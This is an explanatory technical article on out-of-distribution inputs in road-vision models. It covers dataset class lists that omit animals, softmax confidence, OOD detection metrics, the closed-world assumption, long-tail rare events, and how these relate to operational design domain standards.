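# Out-of-distribution inputs in deployed road-vision models: why the closed-world assumption fails on real roads

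## How a vision model for the road is trained and used

A road-vision model is a neural network that takes camera images and labels what they contain, such as cars, pedestrians, road surface and sky. Carmakers use these models in driver assistance and driverless taxis, and road authorities use them in fixed roadside cameras. Engineers train a model on a finite collection of images with a fixed list of object classes, but almost anything can appear on the roads where it is used. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from the distribution of the training data in appearance, class or both. For a model trained only on images from German cities, a kangaroo in front of the car is an OOD input, and a deer on an unlit road may be one too. The usual way of building and testing these models assumes that inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data and belong to the classes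 on the training list. This is called the closed-world assumption, and it does not hold on real roads.

### Three tasks on one street

A street in daylight might have a parked car, a cyclist riding past it, two pedestrians on the pavement and a row of trees behind them. A vision model can describe this scene at three levels of detail.

Image classification gives the whole picture one label, or one label per question. In *BDD100K*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) built a dataset from 100,000 videos uploaded by US drivers, and tagged images with one of six weather conditions, one of six scene types and one of three times of day. For the street above, the right output would be roughly "clear, city street, daytime". The task is harder than it sounds, and the network they trained averaged only about 50 to 60% accuracy on weather and scene.

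Object detection models also locate objects, by outputting a rectangular box and a class for each one they find. For the street, the model outputs a box for the car, one for each pedestrian, and (under the BDD100K rules) separate boxes for the cyclist and the bicycle. A box only roughly captures an object's shape. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) shows an example in which most pixels inside a tight box around a body with outstretched limbs lie outside the body.

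Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. It covers road, sky and trees, which are hard to mark with boxes because they have no countable instances. If the two pedestrians overlap in the image, their pixels merge into a single patch of "person". A variant called instance segmentation keeps them separate.

### Where the class list comes from

All three tasks need someone to write a list of permitted answers. The most influential list for labelling pixels in road scenes comes from Cityscapes, a dataset from 50 cities, mostly in Germany. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) defined 30 classes, chosen for their frequency, relevance to the application, labelling effort and compatibility with older datasets. They left classes that were too rare out of the benchmark, which reduced the list to 19. Eight of these cover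 people and vehicles (person, rider, bicycle, motorcycle, car, truck, bus and train), and the other eleven cover the setting (road, sidewalk, building, wall, fence, pole, traffic sign, traffic light, vegetation, terrain and sky).

That list includes no animals. The Cityscapes definitions put them under "dynamic", a leftover label for movable things that also covers rubbish bins, luggage, chairs and tables. This label belongs to the "void" group, and Cityscapes' *Dataset Overview* marks it as excluded from evaluation. A loose horse therefore has no scored class, although a person riding one counts as a "rider".

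Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) built *nuScenes*, a dataset from Boston and Singapore, picking scenes partly because they contained rare classes such as ambulances and animals. They annotated 23 classes, including "animal". For the detection task, they merged similar classes and removed any with fewer than 10,000 annotations, which left ten. The detection task therefore leaves out animals, debris, ambulances, strollers and wheelchairs.

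COCO, a collection of everyday photographs not made specifically for driving, is the exception. Lin and colleagues started with 272 candidate categories, some of which came from asking children aged four to eight to name what they could see. The team voted on the candidates and dropped those for which it would be hard to find more than 5,000 examples. Kangaroo and deer were candidates but did not make the final list, and camel was never a candidate.

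| Dataset | Classes that count in the main task | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 19 pixel classes | None; annotated as "dynamic" and left out of the score |
| BDD100K | 10 box classes; the same 19 pixel classes as Cityscapes | None |
| nuScenes | 10 box classes | Annotated as "animal", then dropped from the detection task |
| COCO | 80 object classes | Bird, cat, dog, horse, sheep, cow, elephant, bear, zebra, giraffe |

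The BDD100K entry uses the class names in the code of Vis4D, a software library for vision research. BDD100K's longer list of 40 pixel labels also has no label for animals, only the same catch-all "dynamic".

A frequency cut-off makes sense for a benchmark because a handful of examples is too few to measure performance on a class reliably. But it removes objects that are rare in the footage, regardless of the consequences of hitting them.

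### Training and the held-out test

Training starts with people outlining and labelling the parts of each image. Finely labelling one Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half, including quality control. When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of the pixels. Annotators used the label "void" for anything they could not identify, and training ignores those regions.

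The team then divides the images into three sets. Cordts and colleagues put 2,975 images in a training set, 500 in a validation set and 1,525 in a test set whose labels they withheld from the public. They kept all the images from each city in the same set, so a model cannot score well by memorising particular streets.

During training the network takes an image and computes one number per class for each pixel (or, in a detector, for each candidate region). These raw numbers are the logits. They can be large or small, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into positive shares that add up to one:

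pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, and the sum runs over every class on the list. If the list is car, person and bicycle, with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and the shares are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Engineers usually treat the largest share as the model's confidence. The shares must add up to one, so softmax still divides 100% among car, person and bicycle when the pixel is on a kangaroo. This is part of the reason networks can be confidently wrong about animals.

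A loss function measures how far the shares are from the human label. The standard choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the share that the correct class received. In the example, the loss is 0.07 if the pixel really is a car and 4.07 if it is a bicycle. An algorithm calculates how changing each of the network's weights would affect the loss, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many thousands of small batches of images.

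In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) at the car supplier Bosch point out that standard losses weight every data point equally, whereas a safety engineer cares more about some errors than others. Unless someone adds weights by hand, mislabelling a pixel of sky adds as much to the loss as mislabelling a pixel of a child. They also note that minimising the average loss makes sense only if the training images are independent samples from the distribution of interest, and that such samples are very hard to get for anything as varied as road scenes.

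Developers use the validation set to make choices that training does not settle, such as when to stop. Cordts and colleagues stopped training their baseline detector once the validation error had levelled off, after 120,000 iterations. The test set is used last, to score the trained model. The usual score for pixel labelling is intersection over union, which is calculated for each class by dividing the number of correctly labelled pixels by the sum of those pixels, the false alarms and the misses. Void pixels, which include dogs in Cityscapes, are not counted, so a network could label every dog in the test set as road without lowering its score.

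Dataset makers try to make the test images resemble the training images. Cordts and colleagues balanced the three parts of their dataset by city size, region and time of year. The parts of nuScenes have the same mix of countries, rain and night. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) explains that with a mismatched test set, random fluctuations would make the ranking of competing methods less reliable. The paper compares validation and test scores for 32 detection methods across three driving datasets and reports a median gap of 1.6% on nuScenes, 3.8% on Waymo's dataset and 3.6% on the older KITTI.

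A small gap between training and test images helps when ranking methods, but it also means the test measures only performance on more images of the same kind. The training and test images in Cityscapes were all taken in daytime and in good or medium weather, so even a perfect score is no evidence of how well a model works at night.

### From scores to boxes

A segmentation network can simply assign each pixel the class with the largest softmax share. A detector needs more steps because most of an image contains no object to detect. Cordts and colleagues used Fast R-CNN, an early and widely copied detector that scores each candidate region for every class on the list and for "background", which means the region holds no listed object. The software then discards boxes that score below a confidence threshold and removes near-duplicates that cover the same object.

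Suppose a region gets 0.55 for car, 0.40 for background and 0.05 for everything else. The detector outputs a car if the threshold is 0.5, but nothing if it is 0.7. People choose the threshold, and a lower one catches more real objects but also lets through more false ones. Many newer detectors drop the softmax and score each class separately as a yes-or-no question, so background just means that every score is low.

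Detection and segmentation training treat unlisted animals differently. If deer is not a class, annotators draw no box around a deer in a training image, so standard detector training treats that region as background and pushes the network towards outputting nothing there. In Cityscapes, a segmentation dataset, the deer's pixels are labelled void and excluded from the loss, so training does not constrain the network's output on them. The detector's case is harder to handle downstream, because a deer treated as background produces the same output as an empty road.

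### In a car and on a pole

The vision model is one of the first steps in a driving system's processing chain. The nuScenes cars carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Caesar and colleagues describe these sensors as complementary. Cameras record colour and edges, which help distinguish classes of object, but distance is hard to recover from an image. Lidar locates points accurately in three dimensions, but the points are sparse and its range is typically 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly, but its returns are sparser than lidar's and less precise in position.

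Software combines these signals into a list of objects. A tracker links detections from one moment to the next, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planner chooses the car's path and speed, often using a detailed map. Errors in one stage can cause errors in later ones. Fong and colleagues observe that tracking performance depends largely on detection performance, and since 2020 the nuScenes benchmark has included a measure of how much a planner's output changes when it receives a detector's boxes instead of human-made ones. Some newer systems train a single network to go from sensor data to the car's future path, which makes the stages less distinct.

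A perception error does not always lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also orders a stop, the car still stops. Similarly, a car may well brake correctly for a cow that the network labels "horse", but if the network does not detect the cow, the planner must rely on any lidar or radar the car has.

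A fixed roadside camera uses the same kind of network in a much shorter processing chain. It watches one stretch of road from a pole, and its output goes to a flashing warning sign, a control room or a log, with no planner and often no second sensor to check it against. The view barely changes, so engineers can collect training images at the exact spot, which no carmaker can do for every road. But the camera has to work at night and in every season, and an animal at the far edge of the frame may cover only a few pixels. If the threshold is too low, the sign flashes at shadows until drivers stop paying attention, and if it is too high, the sign stays off when a deer walks out.

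### Measuring whether a strange input stands out

Some systems also score how unfamiliar an input is. The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax share. Researchers test such a score on a set of familiar inputs and a set of OOD inputs, and usually report two figures.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the detector scores a random OOD input as stranger than a random familiar one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold changes. FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs, so lower is better.

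Suppose a strangeness score runs from 0 to 1, and a test uses ten ordinary street images and twenty images of deer. The ordinary images score 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80. Sixteen of the deer images score 0.90, three score 0.50, and one, in which the deer is barely visible, scores 0.02. Pairing each deer image with each ordinary image gives 200 pairs, and AUROC is the share of them in which the deer image scores higher. The sixteen deer images at 0.90 score higher in all 160 of their pairs, the three at 0.50 in eight pairs each, and the last in none. That makes 184 pairs out of 200, an AUROC of 0.92. To catch 95% of the deer images, or nineteen of them, the threshold has to drop to 0.50, which also flags two of the ten ordinary images, so FPR95 is 20%.

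Even with an AUROC of 0.92, a 20% false-alarm rate would flag more than two ordinary frames every second on a camera that delivers 12 frames a second, as those on the nuScenes cars did, and the detector would still miss the faint deer. Published FPR95 figures are comparable only if they use the same convention. Some papers reverse the roles of familiar and OOD inputs, setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and reporting the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted.

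## What the closed-world assumption says and why roads break it

The closed-world assumption is that the class list is complete and that the data a model receives in use resembles its training data. These are separate claims, but the 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* includes both in a single definition.

Many definitions mention only the resemblance. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, both describe test data drawn "i.i.d." from the training distribution. The abbreviation stands for "independent and identically distributed": every image comes from the same source, and no image depends on the ones before it. (Consecutive video frames already strain the independence part, since each looks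 much like the last.) *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) expresses the "identically distributed" part as an equation:

P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y)

Here X is the image and Y is its correct label. The equation covers how images look, how often each class appears, and which label goes with which image.

The claim about the list of classes is worth keeping separate from the equation for two reasons, even though the equation, read strictly, already fails when a class appears in use that had no chance of appearing in training. First, the two problems need different repairs. If the training set shows deer only in daylight, engineers can add night images under the existing label, but to cover kangaroos, which have no label, they must change the list. Second, the list can be incomplete even when the sampling is perfect, because people write it from a finite collection of images. If one road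 image in a million contains a camel, a random sample of 100,000 images has about a 90% chance of containing none.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the two kinds of failure separately in *SDAC*, a set of simulated driving scenes. The normal scenes had clear weather and four object classes (cars, people, motorcycles and bicycles). One test set kept those classes and added rain and fog, while another kept the clear weather and added trucks and buses. Models built on the closed-world assumption performed significantly worse on the abnormal sets.

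### From airline databases to images

The term "closed-world assumption" comes from logic. In *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977, published as a chapter in 1978), Reiter asked how a database should treat a statement when it has no record of whether it is true. In his airline example, if no entry shows that Air Canada flight 103 connects Vancouver with Toulouse, a closed-world system treats the connection as false. Under the open-world assumption, the missing entry proves nothing. The closed-world assumption is convenient because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and it removes the need to list them.

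Reiter wrote that this convention presumes "total knowledge about the domain being represented". He also showed that it can produce contradictions. Suppose a database records that a flight leaves from either Boston or New York, but not which. The system can prove neither, so it concludes that both are false, which contradicts the record.

A class list in vision is closer to a companion idea, that the individuals in the database are the only ones that exist. Reiter (1981) called this the domain closure assumption in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*. Similarly, a segmentation network with 19 classes treats those classes as the only ones that exist.

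Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) formalised the problem for computer vision in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They observed that almost all recognition experiments had been "closed set", meaning that every class in the test had also been in training. In open-set recognition, the model has to classify the known classes and reject inputs that belong to none of them. For instance, a biologist's program for recognising one species of fish has to reject every other object that might pass the camera.

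Their formal definition penalises what they called open space risk, the fraction of all possible inputs a model would label "dog" that lie far from any training example. A boundary that separates dogs from frogs and birds can put a raccoon on the dog side, because nothing in training limited how far "dog" extends.

Those experiments used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2015) studied the same problem in neural networks and identified the softmax function as a significant part of it, because softmax divides all the probability among known classes. In their examples, a network labelled a photograph of rocks "baseball" and an unfamiliar fish "hammerhead shark". They proposed a replacement for softmax that reserves some probability for "unknown".

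### Measuring openness

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how far a recognition problem is from closed:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

A detector trained on the ten nuScenes detection classes, and required to identify all of them, has ten target classes. If the test contains only those ten, openness is 1 − √(20/20), or zero. If the test adds thirty unlisted kinds of object, such as kangaroos, camels and mattresses, there are forty testing classes and openness is 1 − √(20/50), about 37%. With a thousand testing classes, it reaches 86%. The square root makes openness rise gradually. Scheirer and colleagues noted that openness approaches 100% for almost any unconstrained real-world problem.

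Openness is much more useful for describing an experiment, where someone has chosen the classes and can count them, than a road, where nobody knows how many kinds of object will appear. It also gives the same weight to a kind of object that appears once as to one that appears daily. It ignores how closely test images resemble training images, so a test containing only listed classes, all photographed in fog, has an openness of zero.

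### Why a test score does not carry over to the road

The argument against relying on a test score has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A score on held-out images estimates error only for inputs drawn in the same way as those images.
2. Whatever the input, the model returns a listed class or "background".
3. Roads supply objects outside the list and scenes outside the collection.
4. So the score does not bound the model's error in use.

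A little arithmetic shows what the held-out score leaves out. Let q be the share of inputs in use that are unlike the test set. Then:

error in use = (1 − q) × error on familiar inputs + q × error on unfamiliar inputs

The test estimates only the error on familiar inputs. Suppose that error is 2% and the share of unfamiliar inputs, q, is 1%. The error in use is then 1.98% if the model gets every unfamiliar input right and 2.98% if it gets every one wrong. The average changes by at most one percentage point, but that range could include both a model that recognises every stray animal and one that misses them all, and the two could have identical test scores. The test does not measure q either. If the same model is used somewhere with very different streets and q rises to 20%, its error could be as high as 21.6%.

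Counting safe miles instead of test images does not avoid the problem. In a December 2025 exchange on a system-safety mailing list, Lorenzo Strigini pointed out that the standard statistical argument from accident-free driving assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes (quoted in Jones, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). The safety researcher Philip Koopman added in the same thread that every software update and every change in the operating environment could invalidate earlier experience (Koopman, 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*).

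Conventional classifiers are forced to answer by design. As Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) explain in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, they always output the most likely class on their list, so they can only mislabel something from outside it. Gong and colleagues trained a segmentation network without a bus class, then showed it a road scene from their simulator with an overturned white bus lying straight ahead. The network labelled the bus as background buildings.

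A class for everything else, such as a detector's "background" class or an "other" class added to a classifier, may not stop a model from mistaking unfamiliar objects for known ones. In *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) trained Faster R-CNN, a detector with a background class, on an older photograph collection whose 20 classes include cows and horses but not elephants. When they gave it a picture of elephants, it reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93.

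They explain that a background class learns from the regions around the listed objects, such as grass, trees and sky, which they call "known unknowns". No dataset can sample every other kind of object, so nothing in training teaches the network to classify an elephant as background rather than as a cow. Bendale and Boult make the same point about an "other" class. The background score is also a weak safeguard at run time. Dhamija and colleagues found that it is often higher than the correct class's score even for familiar objects, so these detectors judge each class score separately, and "cow" can pass its threshold whatever the background score is.

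*Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* makes more use of the background than standard training does. Its method searches the background of training images for objects nobody annotated and uses them to train an extra "unknown" class. This broadens the class, but its examples still come from the same collection of images. On a road, correctly rejecting an object that belongs to none of the known classes can still be a failure. A program that counts cows is right to ignore an elephant, but a car must detect that something large is in its lane.

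### The long tail of rare objects

Roads produce many kinds of rare event. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) collects examples that include a zoo breakout, a trailer carrying a tree, a stop sign printed on a billboard and a delivery robot. Engineers call such events the long tail, because a ranking of events by frequency starts with a few common kinds and continues with a very long run of uncommon ones. *“Curse of rarity” for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes the challenge as handling "seemingly endless low-probability events". Each kind of event has a tiny probability, but there are so many kinds that together they account for a significant share of everything that happens.

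The tail is so long partly because scenes combine many features. If a scene has 20 independent features, such as lighting, road surface, clothing and what the vehicle ahead is carrying, and each has an unusual value 1% of the time, then any particular pair of unusual values occurs together in one scene in 10,000. But there are 190 possible pairs, and about one scene in 60 contains at least one of them. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether a child in a yellow raincoat and red boots, surrounded by reflected red lights, is an edge case for a driverless taxi. Nothing in that scene is exotic by itself, and every list of classes includes "person".

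Bogdoll separates this tail from events that nobody has yet recorded. The frequency of those events is unknown and depends on the place, though people tend to assume that they are rare too. A kangaroo, for example, is an ordinary hazard in much of rural Australia even though it is an oddity in a dataset from German cities.

Fleet size also affects how often a company meets rare events. If an event happens once in 100 million kilometres, someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would expect to wait more than 6,000 years for it. A fleet of 10,000 taxis, each covering 60,000 kilometres a year, would meet it about six times a year. The risk per kilometre is the same, but the fleet operator has a recurring problem, and because every car runs the same software, any of them may make the same mistake. Squair (2018), in *Internal Concerns at Uber Before March Fatal Crash*, relays Koopman's warning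 that very rare events will become visible when a company moves to production and multiplies its vehicles.

A growing fleet also collects more data, and enough driving will close the gap for any single hazard. Once engineers have images of camels and a label for them, camels stop being a surprise, provided no frequency cut-off removes the class again, as happened to animals in nuScenes. Whether more driving can close the gap for the whole tail of surprises depends on the tail's shape. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warns that a heavy tail could defeat a development process of driving, failing and fixing.

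Suppose a fleet fails once every 10,000 kilometres, and engineers permanently fix each hazard after the fleet first meets it. If there are 100 hazards, each occurring once per million kilometres, the fleet has met about 99 of them after 5 million kilometres, and failures have nearly stopped. If there are a million hazards, each occurring once per 10 billion kilometres, the initial failure rate is the same, but after 5 million kilometres the engineers have made about 500 fixes and the failure rate has fallen by only 0.05%.

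This arithmetic assumes that each fix helps with only one hazard. *What's Hard About Long Tails?* agrees, arguing that rare problems differ in kind, so patching one leaves the others in place. For a model that learns from examples, this is probably too pessimistic. Images of deer may well help it recognise elk, and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* itself accepts that generalising from observed cases to whole classes of unusual situation will help. The disagreement is about how far such learning generalises, which also matters for newer open-vocabulary models that have no fixed class list. More data narrows the gap, but the number of kilometres driven doesn't show how much of it remains.

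### Narrowing the domain, and when the assumption is harmless

An operator can try to limit the variety a driving system encounters by narrowing its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which its designers intend it to work. Bogdoll notes that in 2025 the most advanced driverless fleets in the United States and China each operated in a geographically small domain. A company that drives only in one city, in daylight and dry weather, can collect training images that closely resemble what its cars' cameras will record. Even so, conditions can change during a trip. Gong and colleagues give the example of rain starting in a domain defined by clear skies.

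Restricting cars to certain roads, hours and weather is much less effective against objects missing from the model's class list than against unfamiliar driving conditions. An operator can keep its cars off unlit roads, but it can't keep a horse from getting through a fence onto a road they use.

The assumption is safe where someone controls what can appear. In Reiter's example, the airline decides which flights exist and can list them all. Factory inspection comes close, because a camera watches one product on one assembly line. But Yang and colleagues point out that even there the range of possible defects is large and unknown, so an inspection system learns what a normal product looks like and flags any departure from it.

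The closed-world assumption is also harmless where mistakes have no serious consequences. Yang and colleagues mention a food classifier that receives a selfie, and nobody is hurt if it labels the selfie a dessert. On a road, the equivalent is an error that doesn't change what the car does, or one that another sensor catches in time.

Engineers have more control over what a fixed roadside camera sees than over what a car meets on the open road, but less than they would have in a factory. If they train the model on images from the camera's exact location, the images it sees in use will be about as similar to its training images as they can be outdoors, but the engineers still can't control which animals cross the road.

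## Unfamiliar to the model and outside the design domain: two boundaries

A road scene can be unlike anything in a vision model's training data, and it can also fall outside the conditions a driving system's designers planned for. Engineers sometimes call both "out of distribution", but either can happen without the other. For example, a wild animal is often unfamiliar to the model even on a road where the system is designed to drive.

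### Covariate shift and semantic shift

The distribution of images and labels in the closed-world equation, P(X, Y), is the product of two parts:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) covers which images turn up and how often, and P(Y | X) gives the correct label for an image. In covariate shift, the first part changes and the second stays the same:

P_train(X) ≠ P_use(X), while P_train(Y | X) = P_use(Y | X)

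A deer at night is still a deer, although its pixels look very different from those of a deer at noon. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* gives the example of a dog that sits on grass in the training images and wears a raincoat against a dark background in the test. The car itself can also make its input unfamiliar. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, include cameras that start to produce blurred images and sensor mountings that degrade and vibrate.

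Covariate shift can raise a model's error rate even when training included every kind of image. Suppose 90% of the deer images in a dataset were taken in daylight and 10% at night, and the model misses 2% of deer by day and 30% by night. On held-out images from the same collection, it misses 4.8% of deer. If a roadside camera records 80% of its deer at night, the model misses 24.4% of them. "Shift" describes a stream of images like this one, whereas "OOD input" describes a single image.

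Semantic shift is the appearance of a class that is not on the training list. For a kangaroo:

P_train(Y = kangaroo) = 0, while P_use(Y = kangaroo) > 0

Papers use different notation for the arrival of a new class. Hodge and colleagues call it a label shift, because P(Y) has changed. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* defines semantic shift as a change in P(Y | X), and gives the example of a dog-and-cat classifier that is shown a fox. That definition also covers cases with no new object. If a road authority reclassifies people on electric scooters from pedestrians to riders, the correct labels change for the same images. Hodge and colleagues call this a concept shift.

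The two main kinds often arrive together. A kangaroo at night is a new class in unfamiliar light.

### Near, far, anomalous and adversarial inputs

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. A near-OOD input looks like one of the classes the model was trained on, as an elk does when those classes include deer. A far-OOD input looks like none of them, and an image taken through a mud-covered lens is an extreme case. No agreed threshold separates near from far, and the distance depends on the training classes, so an elk is much further out for a model trained only on cars and people.

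Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to flag, but the resulting mistake may be mild. A car that mistakes an elk for a deer will probably brake anyway. Mistakes about electric scooters are more troublesome. Abrecht and colleagues point out that many detection datasets predate these scooters, so a detector would generally classify a rider as a pedestrian. A planner that predicts motion at walking pace could then misjudge where the rider will be two seconds later.

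"Anomaly" is a looser word. Hodge and colleagues group anomaly, novelty and outlier detection with open-set recognition under "generalized OOD". In road vision, an anomaly is usually an object or patch in an otherwise ordinary scene, and anomaly segmentation means marking the pixels that belong to no known class. A kangaroo 60 pixels wide and 100 pixels high covers about 0.65% of a 1280 × 720 image. The rest of the image may be entirely familiar, so a strangeness score for the whole image could be normal.

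An adversarial input is deliberately constructed to make the model fail. Abrecht and colleagues describe a patch, placed in the scene, that makes a network miss a stop sign. The sign is on the class list and a human driver would still recognise it, so there is no semantic shift. The patch exploits what they call the brittleness of neural networks, meaning that a small change to the input can flip the output. After engineers fix the model, an attacker can look for a new pattern, which does not happen with inputs that are unfamiliar by accident, such as a kangaroo.

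### What the ODD standards include

The operational design domain (ODD) belongs to the whole driving system, of which the vision model is one part. Carmakers generally use the definition in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which also sets out the levels of driving automation. An ODD is the conditions in which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function", which can include limits on place, weather, time of day, traffic and type of road. One example is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. Another is a lorry that carries parts by day along a fixed route from a sea port to a distribution centre 30 miles away. None of the five examples that accompany the definition mentions animals.

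The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), provides a taxonomy for describing an ODD, with three main branches covering scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. A deer fits ISO's definition of a dynamic element, a "movable object or actor". It fits the definition of a "traffic agent", "anyone who uses a road", less well because "anyone" suggests a person. ISO includes horse riders among vulnerable road users. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) bases its category of road users on ISO's traffic agents and lists vehicles, motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians.

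The British specification that preceded the ISO standard, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), required that traffic agent type "shall include vulnerable road users and animals". Its sample ODD for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park explicitly permits animals. According to *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025), from the national standards body BSI, the British specification informed the ISO standard, and BSI has since turned it into guidance on applying that standard.

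Manufacturers decide which conditions to list under each heading of a taxonomy. Shakeri (2024), in *Defining OD and Specifying ODDs Current Practices Standards and a Systematic Approach*, summarises the conditions that Mercedes published for Drive Pilot, a system that drives in motorway traffic jams. They include an Autobahn with at least two lanes, heavy traffic, speeds up to 60 km/h, visible lane markings and no tunnels. The system hands back control in heavy rain, in fog or at a construction site. Shakeri's summary does not include any condition about animals.

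If an ODD does not mention animals, whether it includes them depends on how the developer wrote it. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes two modes in OpenODD, a format from the industry association ASAM. Restrictive mode excludes anything the developer did not specify, and permissive mode includes it. A kangaroo that nobody thought of is therefore outside a restrictive ODD but inside a permissive one. Khastgir adds that developers who use a broad term must cover everything the taxonomy puts under it. The taxonomy puts animals under traffic, so an ODD that allows "traffic" without qualification allows animals too.

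Two cars on the same road can also have different ODDs. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) says that an ODD is a property of one vehicle system and changes with its sensors and design. By this argument, ISO's ODD taxonomy is really a way to describe the world the vehicle drives in. ISO has separate terms for parts of that world. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where an operator intends to deploy the system, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

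### A picture of both boundaries

Hodge and colleagues draw the two boundaries in one diagram, with four labelled regions:

- W is the world, meaning all the data the system could possibly experience.
- C is the ODD, the part of W in which developers have to show that the system is safe.
- M is what the model has learned, which only approximates C.
- B marks gaps inside M, where the model fails because of its structure or the way engineers trained it.

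A traffic-sign detector can go wrong in three places. For a car developed for the European market, a Chinese sign is outside the design domain, C. A rare European sign with very few training images is inside C but may be outside M. A sign that the model failed to learn because engineers tuned the training for the best overall score falls in B. Level 5 automation by definition has no ODD limits, so C is as large as W and nothing the system meets can be outside its design domain.

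The detector gets a European sign wrong with both the rare sign and the sign in B, but the causes and repairs differ. More images should help with the rare sign, whereas a gap in B calls for a change to the model or its training. A single failure is not enough to tell the two apart.

The diagram also allows for a case that Hodge and colleagues do not discuss, an input outside C that the model handles well. The limits of the training data rarely match those of the ODD exactly. If a company collects images around the clock and then restricts its cars to daylight, the model has learned about night scenes that the ODD excludes.

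### Running hard cases through the picture

Suppose a car is designed to drive on Swedish country roads by day and night. Its detector was trained to recognise deer, mostly from daylight images, as well as cows and lorries. Its operational design domain (ODD) specifies roads, weather and speeds in permissive mode and has no entry for animals.

| What the car meets | Inside the ODD (C)? | Within what the model learned (M)? |
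|---|---|---|
| Deer at noon | Yes | Yes, though it may fall in a gap (B) |
| The same deer at night | Yes | Barely; covariate shift |
| Escaped kangaroo in Sweden | Yes | No; semantic shift |
| Kangaroo in Australia | No | No; semantic shift |
| Chinese sign in China | No | No; semantic shift |
| Cow printed on a lorry in Sweden | Yes | In part; each element is familiar, the combination is not |

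The deer at night is OOD but inside the ODD. The designers promised night driving, so they cannot excuse a miss by saying the training images were too bright. If they restricted the car to daylight, the same deer would be outside the ODD, even though the detector had not changed.

An ODD restricts where the car drives, not which animals it meets. A Swedish car that encounters a kangaroo escaped from a zoo near Malmö is therefore still within its ODD. In Australia, the same car would be outside it. A carmaker that wants to sell there has to extend both the ODD and the model, so it is relevant that Volvo, a Swedish company, tested its animal detection on kangaroos in Australia.

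Road signs belong to a country's road system, so a developer can write them into the ODD. The car can then use satellite positioning to identify the country before it reaches the first Chinese sign, but no map gives the position of a kangaroo. Hodge and colleagues note that people may still use a car outside its domain, for example by importing one designed for US roads into the United Kingdom. Most of what its camera sees there will be familiar, including pedestrians and parked cars, but the traffic drives on the other side.

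The printed cow is a problem for any definition based on appearance. The patch of pixels that shows it could be identical to a patch from a photograph of a real cow. The correct label for the patch is "cow" in a field and "lorry" on the road, so for the patch alone P(Y | X) has changed while X has not. The surroundings show which label is correct, if the model uses them. A detector that reports a cow may cause needless braking. The picture is not an adversarial input, since the dairy printed it to advertise milk. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, show a real mistake of this kind, in which the widely used detector YOLOv5 labels street art on a building as a bus.

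A model can still work outside the ODD. Suppose a daylight-only car is still driving twenty minutes after sunset when a deer walks out, and the detector has learned enough from dusk images to find it. The ODD limit failed to prevent the car from driving after sunset, but the model still detected the deer. SAE International gives a related example of a motorway feature whose ODD requires clear lane markings. When the markings fade for a short stretch, the feature continues by using a map and following the vehicle ahead. It asks the driver to take over only if the markings stay hidden for longer. SAE International does not necessarily count such brief changes as leaving the ODD. It also allows a system to operate outside its ODD temporarily while bringing the vehicle to a safe stop.

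### Is an unexpected wild animal outside the ODD?

A developer whose car hits a deer might argue that the animal was outside the ODD. If it was, the safety guarantees did not cover the collision, because they apply only inside the domain. The argument has a reasonable basis, since nobody can design for everything and an ODD is the proper place to state limits.

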